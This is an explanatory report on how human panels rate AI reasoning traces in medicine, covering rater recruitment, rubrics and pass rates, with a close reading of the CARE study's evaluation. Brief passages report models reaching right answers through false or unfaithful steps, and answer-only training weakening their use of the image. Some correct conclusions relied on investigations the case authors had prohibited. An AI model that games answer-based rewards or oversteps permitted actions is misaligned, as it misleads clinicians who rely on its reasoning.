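# Human evaluation of AI reasoning traces: raters, pass rates and small expert panels

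## What a reasoning trace is and how a panel rates it

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text, with any tool outputs or image regions, that an AI system shows as the route to its answer. To check whether the steps are sound, researchers often ask people trained in the subject to judge each trace. They then compare the percentage of traces these raters accept with the percentage for another system. Many of the examples come from medicine, where a clinician has to decide whether to act on an AI system's diagnosis and can check little if given only the answer.

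Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that generate text a fragment at a time. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks the model to break a problem into intermediate steps before it answers. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes this as a way to improve results on problems that need reasoning, though the steps can still be wrong. Developers have since trained models to write the steps unprompted. DeepSeek R1, the model studied in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, writes out a chain of thought before it responds. When a system can also call other programs, the trace includes the calls and what they returned, such as a search result or a cropped X-ray. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes chains of tens to hundreds of interdependent steps, where one bad step can spoil everything after it.

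*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a seven-step reasoning trace for a multiple-choice question about how blood flow in the leg veins looks on duplex Doppler, a form of ultrasound. The first four steps restate the question, describe the technique, and mention valves, muscle contraction and gravity, all without a false statement. The first error is in step five, which gives the usual pattern as triphasic (three-phase). Flow in these veins is monophasic, and the triphasic pattern is found in the arteries of the limbs. Step six attributes the triphasic pattern to the valves opening and closing in sequence, which is not a real mechanism, and step seven picks "triphasic" from the options. A language model produced the initial labels for these steps, and graduate students checked them against medical references.

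Step six, like step three, has the grammar and tone of a textbook sentence, so a reader has to know something about vascular ultrasound to question it. This is the basic reason for recruiting raters with medical training.

### Why a right answer does not show that the steps were right

An answer key would catch the leg-vein trace because its final answer is wrong, but it would miss bad steps that lead to a right answer. *Critique of impure reason* separates the "reasoning outcome", which is the conclusion, from "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads there. Most tests of medical models measure only the outcome, typically as a score on licensing-exam questions.

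In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often physics solutions with correct answers contain false steps. They collected 237 step-numbered solutions to 79 hard questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step, which a check of the answers alone would have missed. They counted any false claim about the problem, the physics or the trace's own earlier reasoning as an error, even if the answer didn't depend on it, so not all 24 arguments fail. The labels were also hard to settle, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 himself.

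A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. It may have memorised the question, guessed, or made an error whose effect cancels out. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how traces are structured, found that mistakes in individual steps seldom affect the final answer, because the model abandons the path that contains them or reaches the right conclusion despite them. This is easier with multiple-choice questions. For example, a model can write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still pick the right option, since there are only a few to choose from.

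Medical images add another route. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave medical models shuffled or blank images to see how much the picture mattered. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy while it weakened the models' dependence on the image. A model trained this way can produce fluent radiological description and still take its answer from the wording of the question. (Whether a trace reflects what actually produced the answer, its faithfulness, is a separate matter from whether its statements are true.)

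*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 25 clinical scenarios across 750 real patient cases. For some systems, up to one in five correct conclusions rested on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited.

A model with high reasoning scores can also have low accuracy. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, asked medical professionals to score the written reasoning of twelve models on 500 difficult questions. The score was the share of necessary steps that a trace contained. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the highest reasoning score, 0.759, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69%, but a lower reasoning score. Models sometimes gave partly valid reasoning for a wrong answer or flawed reasoning for a right one.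 The average correlation between accuracy and expert reasoning scores was only 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Rating a trace requires reading its steps. Researchers increasingly use a second language model for this, but Zhou and colleagues found that such a grader's scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27) when it had no reference steps to work from. With expert-written steps to compare against, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. People set the standard in both set-ups. The expert evaluation took about 62 hours on average, against 52 minutes for the fastest of the model graders that used the reference steps, which probably largely explains why human panels tend to be small and rate few cases.

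### The chain of a rating study

A study of this kind moves from a pile of cases to a claim about a system in six steps.

1. The researchers sample cases, usually questions from existing test sets. They may take all kinds of case or only those that the system answered correctly.
2. They show the traces to raters. A rater is a person who judges traces, and the panel is all the raters in one study.
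3. The raters return verdicts. A verdict is one rater's judgement of one trace or one step, such as pass or fail.
4. The researchers turn the verdicts into a pass rate, the share of traces, or of verdicts, that count as passes under some stated rule.
5. They compare that pass rate with the pass rate of a baseline, a second system whose traces go through the same process.
6. They draw a conclusion about the system.

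Studies differ a good deal in how they rate traces. *Critique of impure reason* covers methods ranging from experts identifying fallacies by hand to clinicians scoring traces on a validated rubric. In *ClinicRealm*, a study of clinical prediction, five clinicians gave scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) instead counts errors of named types, such as fixing on a diagnosis too early, and reports at least one such error in 89 of 1,008 evaluations across 17 models. The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. A plain pass rate is cruder than any of these methods because a trace with one error and a trace that is wrong throughout can both count as a "fail".

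Every choice in the evaluation affects what the final pass rate means. If the researchers sample only correct answers, for instance, the pass rate excludes the reasoning behind wrong ones. Researchers who draw a conclusion about the system are also generalizing from the particular traces that the raters judged.

### The human evaluation of CARE

*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers all six steps in one page of an appendix. The paper, by a team from Microsoft Research Asia and Yale University, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The CARE system answers questions about medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The team criticizes most existing systems for going straight from image to answer without showing which part of the image mattered.

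CARE divides the work among several models. Given an image and a question, a small model proposes what to look for, such as an organ, a lesion or a device. A second model marks that finding on the image, pixel by pixel, and attaches a confidence score; the system discards marks that score below 70%. A third model answers the question from the whole image plus one visual aid, which can be a close-up of the marked region, its outline, or a signal that the whole image matters. A coordinator, OpenAI's GPT-5 in the main version, decides which models to call and then checks whether the written reasoning agrees with the answer. If they disagree, the coordinator can run the model again or make the correction itself. The resulting trace therefore contains text from more than one model, interspersed with regions of the image.

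Du and colleagues added the review step because of how they trained the answering model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An attempt earned points for a correct final answer, the right format and, up to a cap, longer reasoning. The score did not depend on whether the reasoning steps were right, and the team acknowledge that the model can produce an answer that is inconsistent with its own reasoning. Averaged over four test sets, the coordinator changed a wrong answer to a right one in 4.84% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 3.05%.

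On those same test sets, CARE averaged 77.54% answer accuracy, against 72.29% for Lingshu-32B, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. The human evaluation was meant to assess the reasoning steps. Its stated purpose was to quantify "accountability", which ordinarily means that an identifiable party has to explain and answer for a decision.

The team drew 35 correctly answered cases at random from the four test sets, so the raters had only the reasoning to judge. Nine raters used a website that displayed the full reasoning process and gave one True/False judgement per case. The baseline was CARE with OpenAI's older GPT-4o as the coordinator in place of GPT-5, and the same CARE models for proposing, marking and answering. In the paragraph reporting the results, this version is called only "the GPT-4o baseline", but GPT-4o is identified as the coordinator in the description of the set-up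 and the table caption.

With GPT-5 as coordinator the pass rate was 82.14%. With GPT-4o it was 73.94%, which leaves a gap of 8.2 percentage points.

Du and colleagues describe their nine raters in two ways in the appendix. They first write that they recruited "nine medical students", then that the nine had no prior knowledge of the work and held or were pursuing a PhD or MD "related to the medical and imaging domain". Someone partway through an MD fits both descriptions. But a person who already has a doctorate is not a medical student in the usual sense, and a doctoral student in medical imaging may be an engineer who has never examined a patient. The appendix does not give the raters' individual degrees, specialties or years of practice.

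The team conclude from the two percentages that CARE's traces are "more factually accurate and visually grounded, thereby offering superior clinical accountability". They explain that time was short and that they could reach only participants with PhD- or MD-level knowledge. They plan to work with clinically experienced experts in future and agree that this is "a critical step towards real-world application". They also restrict CARE to research and rule out its use for diagnosis or treatment.

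Du and colleagues give no confidence interval for either pass rate or for the gap between them, and no statistical test. They do not report how often the nine raters agreed. The raters had no prior knowledge of the project, but Du and colleagues do not say whether they knew which coordinator had produced each trace. They also do not give the number of verdicts per case. The total would be 630 if every rater judged 35 cases under both coordinators, but far lower if the raters divided the cases among themselves. It is also unclear whether the same 35 cases were used for both coordinators, or whether both had answered all of them correctly.

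Other studies of medical reasoning do publish some of these details. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each model's expert score. *ClinicRealm* reports a chance-corrected measure of agreement among its five clinicians for each quality they scored, with values from 0.26 (fair) to 0.79 (substantial).

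## What raters are asked to judge

A single True or False, like the one each CARE rater gave per case, can reflect several different judgements. A rater who answers True may mean that the statements are medically true, that the case or image supports them, that each conclusion follows from the steps before it, that nothing important is missing, or that a doctor could act on the trace without harming the patient. A trace can pass some of these tests and fail others.

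Researchers don't share a vocabulary for these properties. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria in use and sorted them into four groups:

- Groundedness: the step agrees with the information in the question or in any documents that come with it.
- Validity: the step contains no error of inference or calculation, given the steps before it.
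- Coherence: earlier steps supply whatever the step relies on. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the 42 comes from nowhere.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the right answer.

One of their examples is a step that gives 1965 as the year of Albert Einstein's death. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. Some familiar words are also ambiguous, such as "hallucination", which can mean nonsense in one paper and a claim that the source does not support in another. A rater who gets only the word has to guess which meaning applies.

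Medical studies often ask raters to judge completeness and safety as well. For *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two licensed physicians independently rated 12 pairs of traces, with separate entries for factual errors, hallucinations, potential clinical harm and completeness. Separate entries are useful because traces can do better on one property than on another. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, about 90% of the steps that leading medical models write agree with established knowledge, but completeness scores are generally between 70% and 80%.

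### One trace, several verdicts

Take an invented case. A 34-year-old woman has had sharp chest pain and breathlessness for six hours. She takes a contraceptive pill that contains oestrogen. Her pulse is 115 beats a minute, her oxygen saturation is 91%, and her chest X-ray is normal. The accepted diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A model writes this trace:

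1. The chest X-ray is normal, which makes pneumonia less likely.
2. A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the veins that carry blood from the lungs to the heart.
3. Her left calf is swollen, which suggests that a clot formed in the leg.
4. Her pulse is fast and her oxygen is low, so she has a pulmonary embolism.
5. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, and she can go home and have a scan next week.

Step 1 is sound. Step 2 gets the anatomy wrong. Step 3 would be good medicine if her calf were swollen, but the case includes no mention of swelling. Step 4 has true findings and the right diagnosis, but the diagnosis doesn't follow from the findings, because many heart and lung conditions cause a fast pulse and low oxygen. Step 5 has the right diagnosis but a dangerous plan, because a patient with these signs needs urgent care. The trace also leaves out the pill, which raises the risk of clots, and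 a rater who marks steps one at a time has nowhere to record the omission.

| Question put to the rater | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diagnosis right? | Pass | Step 5 names pulmonary embolism |
| Does the trace describe the X-ray correctly? | Pass | Step 1 |
| Are the general medical statements true? | Fail | Step 2 |
| Does the case support every claim about the patient? | Fail | Step 3 |
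| Does each conclusion follow? | Fail | Step 4 |
| Does the trace use every important finding? | Fail | The missing pill |
| Would it be safe to follow? | Fail | The plan in step 5 |

If raters give only one overall verdict, they have to decide how to combine these answers. One careful doctor might excuse the anatomy error in step 2 as a slip while another might not, and a verdict of "False" would not show which fault decided it. Researchers can instead set the rule for combining the answers in advance. The rubric in *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) scores each property 0 or 1, and a trace counts as good only if it passes on every property. That rule is strict, but readers know what a pass means and can look up which property failed.

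The choice of question can change a rate by a factor of ten. Yeadon and colleagues looked at how the error related to the conclusion in each of the 24 physics solutions that had a right answer but a false step. Eight errors were in side explorations, or the model repaired them before it concluded. Seven were in supplementary claims, and another seven were slips in numbers or algebra that left the requested conclusion intact. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the right answer. About 16% of the 154 correct solutions therefore fail if the question is whether every step is true, and about 1% if the question is whether the argument supports the answer. (Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the team present them only as illustrations.)

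### Whole trace, named part or single step

Researchers also have to decide how much text each verdict covers. A verdict on the whole trace is the simplest to collect. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists scored a model's explanations of errors in radiology reports on a five-point scale, with a mean of 4.57. Explanations of factual slips, such as confusing left and right, averaged 4.63, and those of interpretive errors, such as omissions, averaged 4.49. These averages don't show what was wrong with the explanations that scored badly.

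Scoring each part of a trace separately gives more detail. The rubric in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* awards up to four points for summarizing the case and up to two each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives considered. The researchers counted a score of at least 6 out of 10 as high-quality reasoning, a threshold from earlier work, and 91.1% of 1,008 evaluations reached it. A trace can score 6 with full marks for the summary and the diagnoses and nothing for the explanation or the alternatives. Traces earned 90.8% of the available points for explanation but only 76.9% for the summary.

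That study also shows how a good score can coexist with poor results. The best of its 32 models had an overall accuracy of only 68.1%. The models had to request test results before committing to a diagnosis and treatment, and by the last round they were obtaining only 25.7% of the information available. A trace can argue well from the results that a model requested and still miss the diagnosis because of a test it never ordered. (The team used a language model as the grader and checked it against one haematologist.)

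Judging single steps shows where a trace goes wrong, but it requires extra rules. Researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends. Lee and Hockenmaier note that simple cuts, such as one step per sentence, can produce steps of very uneven size. Researchers also need a rule for ideas that the model tries and drops. Zhou and colleagues describe an automated grader that scored a trace higher than the experts did because it credited a tentative line of reasoning and missed that the trace later rejected it. Finally, raters need a rule for errors that result from earlier ones. In the leg-vein trace, the choice of "triphasic" in step seven is false but follows from the mistake in step five, so researchers must decide whether raters should pass it.

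A compromise is to ask raters to identify only the first wrong step. This saves time on long traces, but raters don't judge what comes after the error, including whether the model recovered.

In *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians read real cases in stages and scored, from −2 to +2, how far each new finding should raise or lower the probability of each candidate diagnosis. The team then compared the models' scores with the physicians'. The resulting 787 items, from 194 cases, can be reused for any number of models. This method measures whether a model revises its beliefs as a physician would, but does not assess its written explanation.

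Suppose a panel has time for 300 verdicts and the traces have seven or eight steps each. The raters can judge 300 whole traces, 100 traces in three parts, or about 40 traces step by step. These numbers somewhat exaggerate the difference in coverage, because a rater has to read all the steps before judging a whole trace. Still, judging step by step tells the panel much more about each trace and much less about how the system performs across different cases. Some of the work doesn't need a doctor, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends replacing judgements of plausibility wherever possible with mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying the model's calls to other programs.

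### Jin and colleagues' study of GPT-4 with Vision

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. In this quiz, readers see a medical image, often with a short patient history, and choose from several answers. The journal publishes the right answer with an explanation. The researchers prompted GPT-4V to write three named sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning that used both.

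A senior medical student sorted the questions into nine specialty groups, ranging from 13 questions in neurology to 34 in dermatology. One resident or attending physician in each field took that group. The physicians first answered the questions themselves, without outside resources and then with them. They then read GPT-4V's responses alongside the journal's answers and explanations. They marked each of the three sections in a response "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and gave a reason for any mark other than "correct".

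GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians without outside resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the traces for its 169 correct answers, about 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the 169 traces, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%. These rates add up to more than 35.5% because some traces had flaws in more than one section.

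The flaws vary in seriousness. In one case GPT-4V identified malignant syphilis and cited several pieces of evidence, but did not recognize that the two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another it picked the right eye condition without a sound reason for excluding a similar one with a very different cause. A doctor might excuse the first mistake, but the second could matter a great deal with another patient.

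Jin and colleagues' label definitions also affect what the rates mean. A "correct" image description has to identify all the key visual elements, so a section can lose that label for an omission as well as for a false statement. For the reasoning section, the definition of "incorrect" includes "leading to an incorrect conclusion". A physician who applied it literally could never give that label to a trace with the right answer, however bad its logic, and would have to choose "partially correct". The 12.4% rate of flawed reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how severe the flaws were.

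Earlier in 2024, the same team had reported a lower figure in the preprint *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, where 27.3% of correctly answered questions had a flawed rationale. That version covered only 100 questions, of which GPT-4V answered 88 correctly, so the figure represents 24 rationales. If those verdicts stayed the same in the full set of 207 questions, about 36 of the 81 correct answers among the 107 added questions were flawed, or 44%. The added questions came from a different mix of specialties, with none from dermatology, which accounted for 34 of the first 100. The team also ran them about five months later, on whatever version of GPT-4V was then online. Any of these differences could explain the rise, as could chance or the habits of individual physicians, since only one physician's verdict on each question entered the main analysis.

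Models newer than GPT-4V have shown the same kind of fault. Manual audits in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that they often justified right answers with features that were not in the image. When a model misread the image at the start, its later steps tended to amplify the mistake. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. We can't tell from these results whether models have improved since Jin and colleagues' study, because the cases and the definitions of a flaw differ. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* focused its error analysis on the seven questions out of 100 that DeepSeek R1 got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the model's reasoning was faulty on the 93 it got right.

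### Labelling every step

In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge every reasoning step without a reference answer. For each of 40 real patient cases in paediatric urology, a small language model recommended the next clinical step and explained why. The team split the explanations at natural punctuation breaks into 305 segments of about 40 words each. A senior paediatric urologist with more than 25 years of experience and a junior colleague labelled the segments.

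For every segment the physicians had to decide whether it was clinically appropriate, whether the case supported it, and whether it was safe to trust in the context of the full explanation. They answered all of this with one label:

- "Correct" meant that the segment was appropriate, had support in the case, and left out no qualification that would change its interpretation.
- "Incorrect" meant that it was clinically wrong, contradicted the case, recommended an inappropriate next step or could mislead a decision.
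- "Uncertain" meant that it was not clearly false but was vague, overconfident, incomplete or only partly true.

The last label is easy to misread. It describes a weakness in the segment, not the rater's own doubts, so a physician who doesn't know whether a statement is true has no label to choose.

The physicians marked 160 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. Kohli and colleagues then counted the uncertain segments as problematic, and these made up almost half of the problematic total. A True/False scale would have forced the physicians to mark each uncertain segment true or false.

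In one case, a patient returned for follow-up after an episode of testicular pain. He had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The physicians accepted the model's summary of the pain and its remark that a varicocele can cause a dull ache. They objected to the phrase "benign vascular or mechanical cause" because it didn't specify the cause. They marked the last segment, which ruled out further imaging, as incorrect because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testis.

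Because a single label covers appropriateness, support and safety, it shows where a problem is but not what type it is. The physicians gave the type in short comments on every segment they did not mark correct. Kohli and colleagues say the dataset is small because realistic cases and good annotations are expensive to collect. All the cases come from one narrow specialty and all the traces from one small model, so the 52% rate of correct segments is weak evidence about medical models in general.

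### Separating missing points from wrong ones

Raters who only judge each step can't record an omission, as the missing contraceptive pill showed. *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by starting from a reference trace, which a language model turns into a checklist of separate points. Each point belongs to one of three axes: perception (what the image shows), medical knowledge (general facts) or rationale (the links from evidence to answer). A grader then compares a new trace with each point twice.

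The presence score, *p*, is 0 if the trace never raises the topic, 1 if it does so vaguely and 2 if it does so clearly. The correctness score, *c*, is +1 if the trace gets the point right, −1 if it gets it wrong and 0 if the trace doesn't meaningfully address it. For an axis *a* with *N* points, presence is the average of *p*/2:

$$\text{Presence}_a = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i \in a}\frac{p_i}{2}$$

Correctness is the share of the points raised (those with *p* of at least 1) that have *c* = +1. The trace score multiplies the two on each axis and averages the results:

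$$\text{TraceScore} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a}\text{Presence}_a \times \text{Correctness}_a$$

The chest-pain trace can serve as an example, with a checklist of five points:

| Axis | Point on the checklist | *p* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The X-ray is normal | 2 | +1 |
| Knowledge | Pills with oestrogen raise the risk of clots | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | An embolism blocks arteries of the lungs | 2 | −1 |
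| Rationale | A normal X-ray makes pneumonia less likely | 2 | +1 |
| Rationale | Fast pulse and low oxygen make an embolism more likely, without proving it | 2 | −1 |

Perception scores 1 × 1 = 1, knowledge 0.5 × 0 = 0, and rationale 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the trace score is 0.5. The omitted pill now lowers the score, but the swollen calf and the advice to go home do not, because neither is on the checklist. A method that measures coverage of a reference can miss false or dangerous material that a model adds.

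Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used language models as graders throughout. A second grading model, from a different company, ranked four models in the same order as the first, with scores within 4.3 points. Three commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were weakest on the image, as GPT-4V had been. On this measure, they lost more by leaving findings out than by misdescribing them. They raised only 63% to 71% of the visual points in the references and got 84% to 91% of those right.

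Scoring each axis separately also shows what a model takes from the picture. When the team replaced every image with a blank one, Gemini 3 Flash's scores for perception and rationale fell by about half, while its knowledge score fell by a quarter. It still answered 55% of the questions correctly, down from 72%.

### What the reference answer does to a rater's attention

Jin and colleagues' physicians had the official answer and explanation when they judged the traces, which helps because physicians make mistakes too. Without outside resources, they had answered 46 of the 207 questions wrongly, and GPT-4V had answered 36 of those correctly. A physician working from memory might have failed a sound trace because it disagreed with their own mistaken diagnosis. Even with outside resources, the physicians got 10 questions wrong. Having the official answer also saves time, since raters don't have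 to solve the case before judging the trace.

The drawback of a reference is that it usually records only one of several acceptable routes. *MedUPS* (2026), a test of language models on uncommon cases, graded each prediction against what a published case report recorded next. On questions about what to do next, roughly three quarters of the graded failures were disagreements over which of several defensible steps came first, and none was a clinical error. These proportions are rough because a language model sorted the failures and no clinician checked its work. A rater given one explanation could easily fail a trace in the same way, for taking a different path. Kohli and colleagues' physicians could accept any defensible recommendation, but they had to rely entirely on their own expertise.

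A reference can also make raters too lenient. Once they know the conclusion is right, they may accept steps that only sound plausible. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues asked an internist to review 100 cases from their test set, with the marked answer, the image, its caption and the surrounding source text on screen. The internist judged the reasoning consistent with the source in all 100 cases. The traces may have been that good, because a language model had already filtered out those it flagged as inconsistent. But seeing the answer and a finished explanation may also have made the internist less critical. The review can't distinguish between these explanations because the internist never judged the same traces without the answer.

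Jin and colleagues' procedure offers some protection because each physician committed to an answer before seeing the official answer. Researchers could go further and collect a verdict on the trace before and after revealing the official answer. Changed verdicts would show how much the raters depend on it.

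## How to recruit, train and blind raters

A specialist, a medical student and an engineer can give different answers to the same question about the same trace. Researchers therefore have to decide whose judgement the pass rate should represent before they recruit anyone. If they want to know how a system's future users would react to its traces, the raters should resemble those users, including in what they overlook. Checking whether the traces are correct requires the most knowledgeable people available, even if they would never use the system.

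Makers of radiology software face a similar choice. To test a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, they have clinicians read images with and without it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these tests, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends readers who represent the clinicians expected to use the product. It warns that a few readers with similar training, such as those all from one clinic, may not represent other clinicians. The guidance is not binding and does not cover panels that rate AI reasoning, but those panels have the same problems.

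Researchers who don't decide whom to recruit get the judgement of whoever was easy to reach, known as a convenience sample. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked physicians to rank answers to patients' questions, some by AI models and some by doctors. They emailed professional contacts and let the recipients pass the invitation on. Of the 52 physicians who completed the survey, 28 had practised for less than five years and 14 were surgeons. Only one worked in Europe, so the European result is one person's opinion on three questions. The researchers also said in the invitation that they were comparing doctors with AI, which may have attracted physicians who already had a view on it.

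### What different raters can check

Eligibility rules turn the choice of raters into criteria that a recruiter can apply, such as a degree, a field, a stage of training or a minimum number of years in practice. If the rule is loose, readers can't tell what the panel was able to notice. Du and colleagues describe the training of CARE's raters in two ways, so those raters could have had very different knowledge. At least one other team excluded medical students in advance.

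The table describes roughly what to expect from four kinds of rater, with some examples from the invented chest-pain trace. Individual raters vary a lot.

| Rater | Can usually check | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical student | Textbook facts, such as which vessels an embolism blocks; whether the case mentions a swollen calf | A plan that sounds reasonable but is unsafe; unusual forms of a disease |
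| Resident (a doctor in specialist training) | Everyday decisions, such as whether a patient with low oxygen can go home | Fine distinctions in fields where the resident has not worked |
| Specialist | Whether a finding is strong enough to support a diagnosis in the specialist's own field | Errors in other fields; technical faults in the software's output |
| Imaging researcher without clinical training | Whether a marked region covers the right structure; whether the text agrees with a measurement | Whether the diagnosis follows; whether the plan is safe |

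The choice can alter a result. In *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education*, radiologists rated chatbots' answers to questions about scans for medical accuracy and clarity, while medical physicists rated technical accuracy. The radiologists gave the newer models lower ratings on complex procedures such as MRI. The physicists' ratings had no such drop, so a panel of physicists alone would have missed the problem. (Some of the difference may come from the questions, since each group judged a different property.)

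Less experienced raters are good enough for some work. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five master's students with medical backgrounds review short traces for 130,146 questions to build training data for a medical image model. About 59% of the questions asked only what type of scan an image was or which part of the body it showed, which a student can check. But 1,022 asked for the type of disease, and some of those required identifying which of three lymphomas appeared in a microscope image, normally a pathologist's job.

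### Whether experience changes the ratings

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, had three radiologists score the reasoning of four AI models about thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. The radiologists had one, five and ten years of experience. The models worked from written descriptions or numerical features of ultrasound scans, not from the images. Each radiologist scored 240 responses from 0 to 5 for "authenticity", meaning how clinically plausible and realistic the reasoning was. Their median scores were:

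| Model | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The junior radiologist scored Grok-3 significantly higher than either colleague did, but the radiologists' scores for the other three models did not differ significantly. Such differences can change which system ranks higher. By median score, the junior radiologist rated Grok-3 above Gemini, the mid-level one rated it a full point below, and the senior one rated the two equally.

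But the study had only one radiologist at each level, so it can't separate the effect of experience from personal taste. The mid-level radiologist also rated Grok-3 more harshly than the senior one did, which doesn't fit a steady effect of experience. Length may have affected the ratings, since a beginner might mistake a long trace for a thorough one, but the study did not test this. On the written descriptions, Grok-3's reasoning had a median of 3,376 words, against 144 for o3.

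A second comparison had several raters at each level of training. In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had seven radiology residents score two models' answers to 27 questions on nine criteria, from 1 to 5. Across both models, the four second-year residents gave a mean score of 4.15 and the three more advanced residents 4.08, which is not a significant difference. For ChatGPT-o1 alone, the second-year residents gave significantly higher scores, at 3.81 against 3.63. The gap between the models was much larger, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging 4.51 and ChatGPT-o1 3.73. All seven residents had reference answers, which may have brought their scores closer together, and none of them was a fully trained specialist.

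In Brooks and colleagues' survey, physicians with under five years in practice gave GPT-4 a mean rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, and those with more than 15 years gave it 1.75. Both groups ranked the doctors' answers last. The more experienced group had only nine physicians, and the team did not test the difference statistically. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rated responses written for internet-based therapy. The five raters who no longer saw patients favoured the model's text more than the others did, by less than one point out of five.

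Some evidence suggests that less experienced raters are more lenient, but the effect is small or based on very few people, and it appears with only some models. There is therefore no basis for applying a fixed correction to junior raters' scores. Researchers with a mixed panel can instead report results separately for each level of experience.

### Specialty, credentials and pay

Experience in one field doesn't fully carry over to another. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, and attending physicians from other fields did significantly worse than attending haematologists. The study tested diagnosis rather than trace rating, but a doctor who can't diagnose a disease will probably struggle to spot a subtle error in reasoning about it.

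Researchers can choose raters to fit the cases or choose cases to fit the raters. *LiveClin* (2026), a test of medical models, recruited 78 licensed physicians to answer cases and gave each case to six doctors in the matching specialty, three at attending level and three at a more senior level. *CLR-voyance* (2026) had two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors, so it selected cases containing the keyword "spine" for the surgeons and "obesity" for the family doctors. Selecting cases this way takes little effort, but it limits the results to those topics.

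A mismatch between the raters' specialties and the tasks does less harm when the raters have an easier job. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks from 21 specialties, and eight of the 11 clinicians who checked them were internists. But specialists had already written the clinical answers, and the 11 only had to confirm that each task reflected the specialist's answer and introduced no danger to the patient. All 11 were recruited through Stanford University networks, so they may share local habits.

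Raters' claimed credentials need checking, especially when recruitment happens online. *ALFA* (2025) recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and selected members who described themselves as physicians, nurses, pharmacists or paramedics. Nobody had verified these roles, so the team added a test of four medical questions. The hardest was worth two points and the others one each, and participants needed more than two points to pass. Only 12 of 40 passed, two of them physicians. Failing doesn't prove that someone lied about their job, since a good paramedic may not know the answer to a hard question about drugs. But without the test, the 28 who failed would have rated as experts. A licence number or a hospital email address would have been a more direct check.

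Pay affects who agrees to take part and how long they will work. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians with 35 and 41 years of experience reviewed cases without pay. Few people that senior will do so unless they have a tie to the project or an interest in it, and researchers can't reasonably ask volunteers for weeks of work. Paying per case rewards speed, which an hourly rate avoids.

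### Practice, testing and workload

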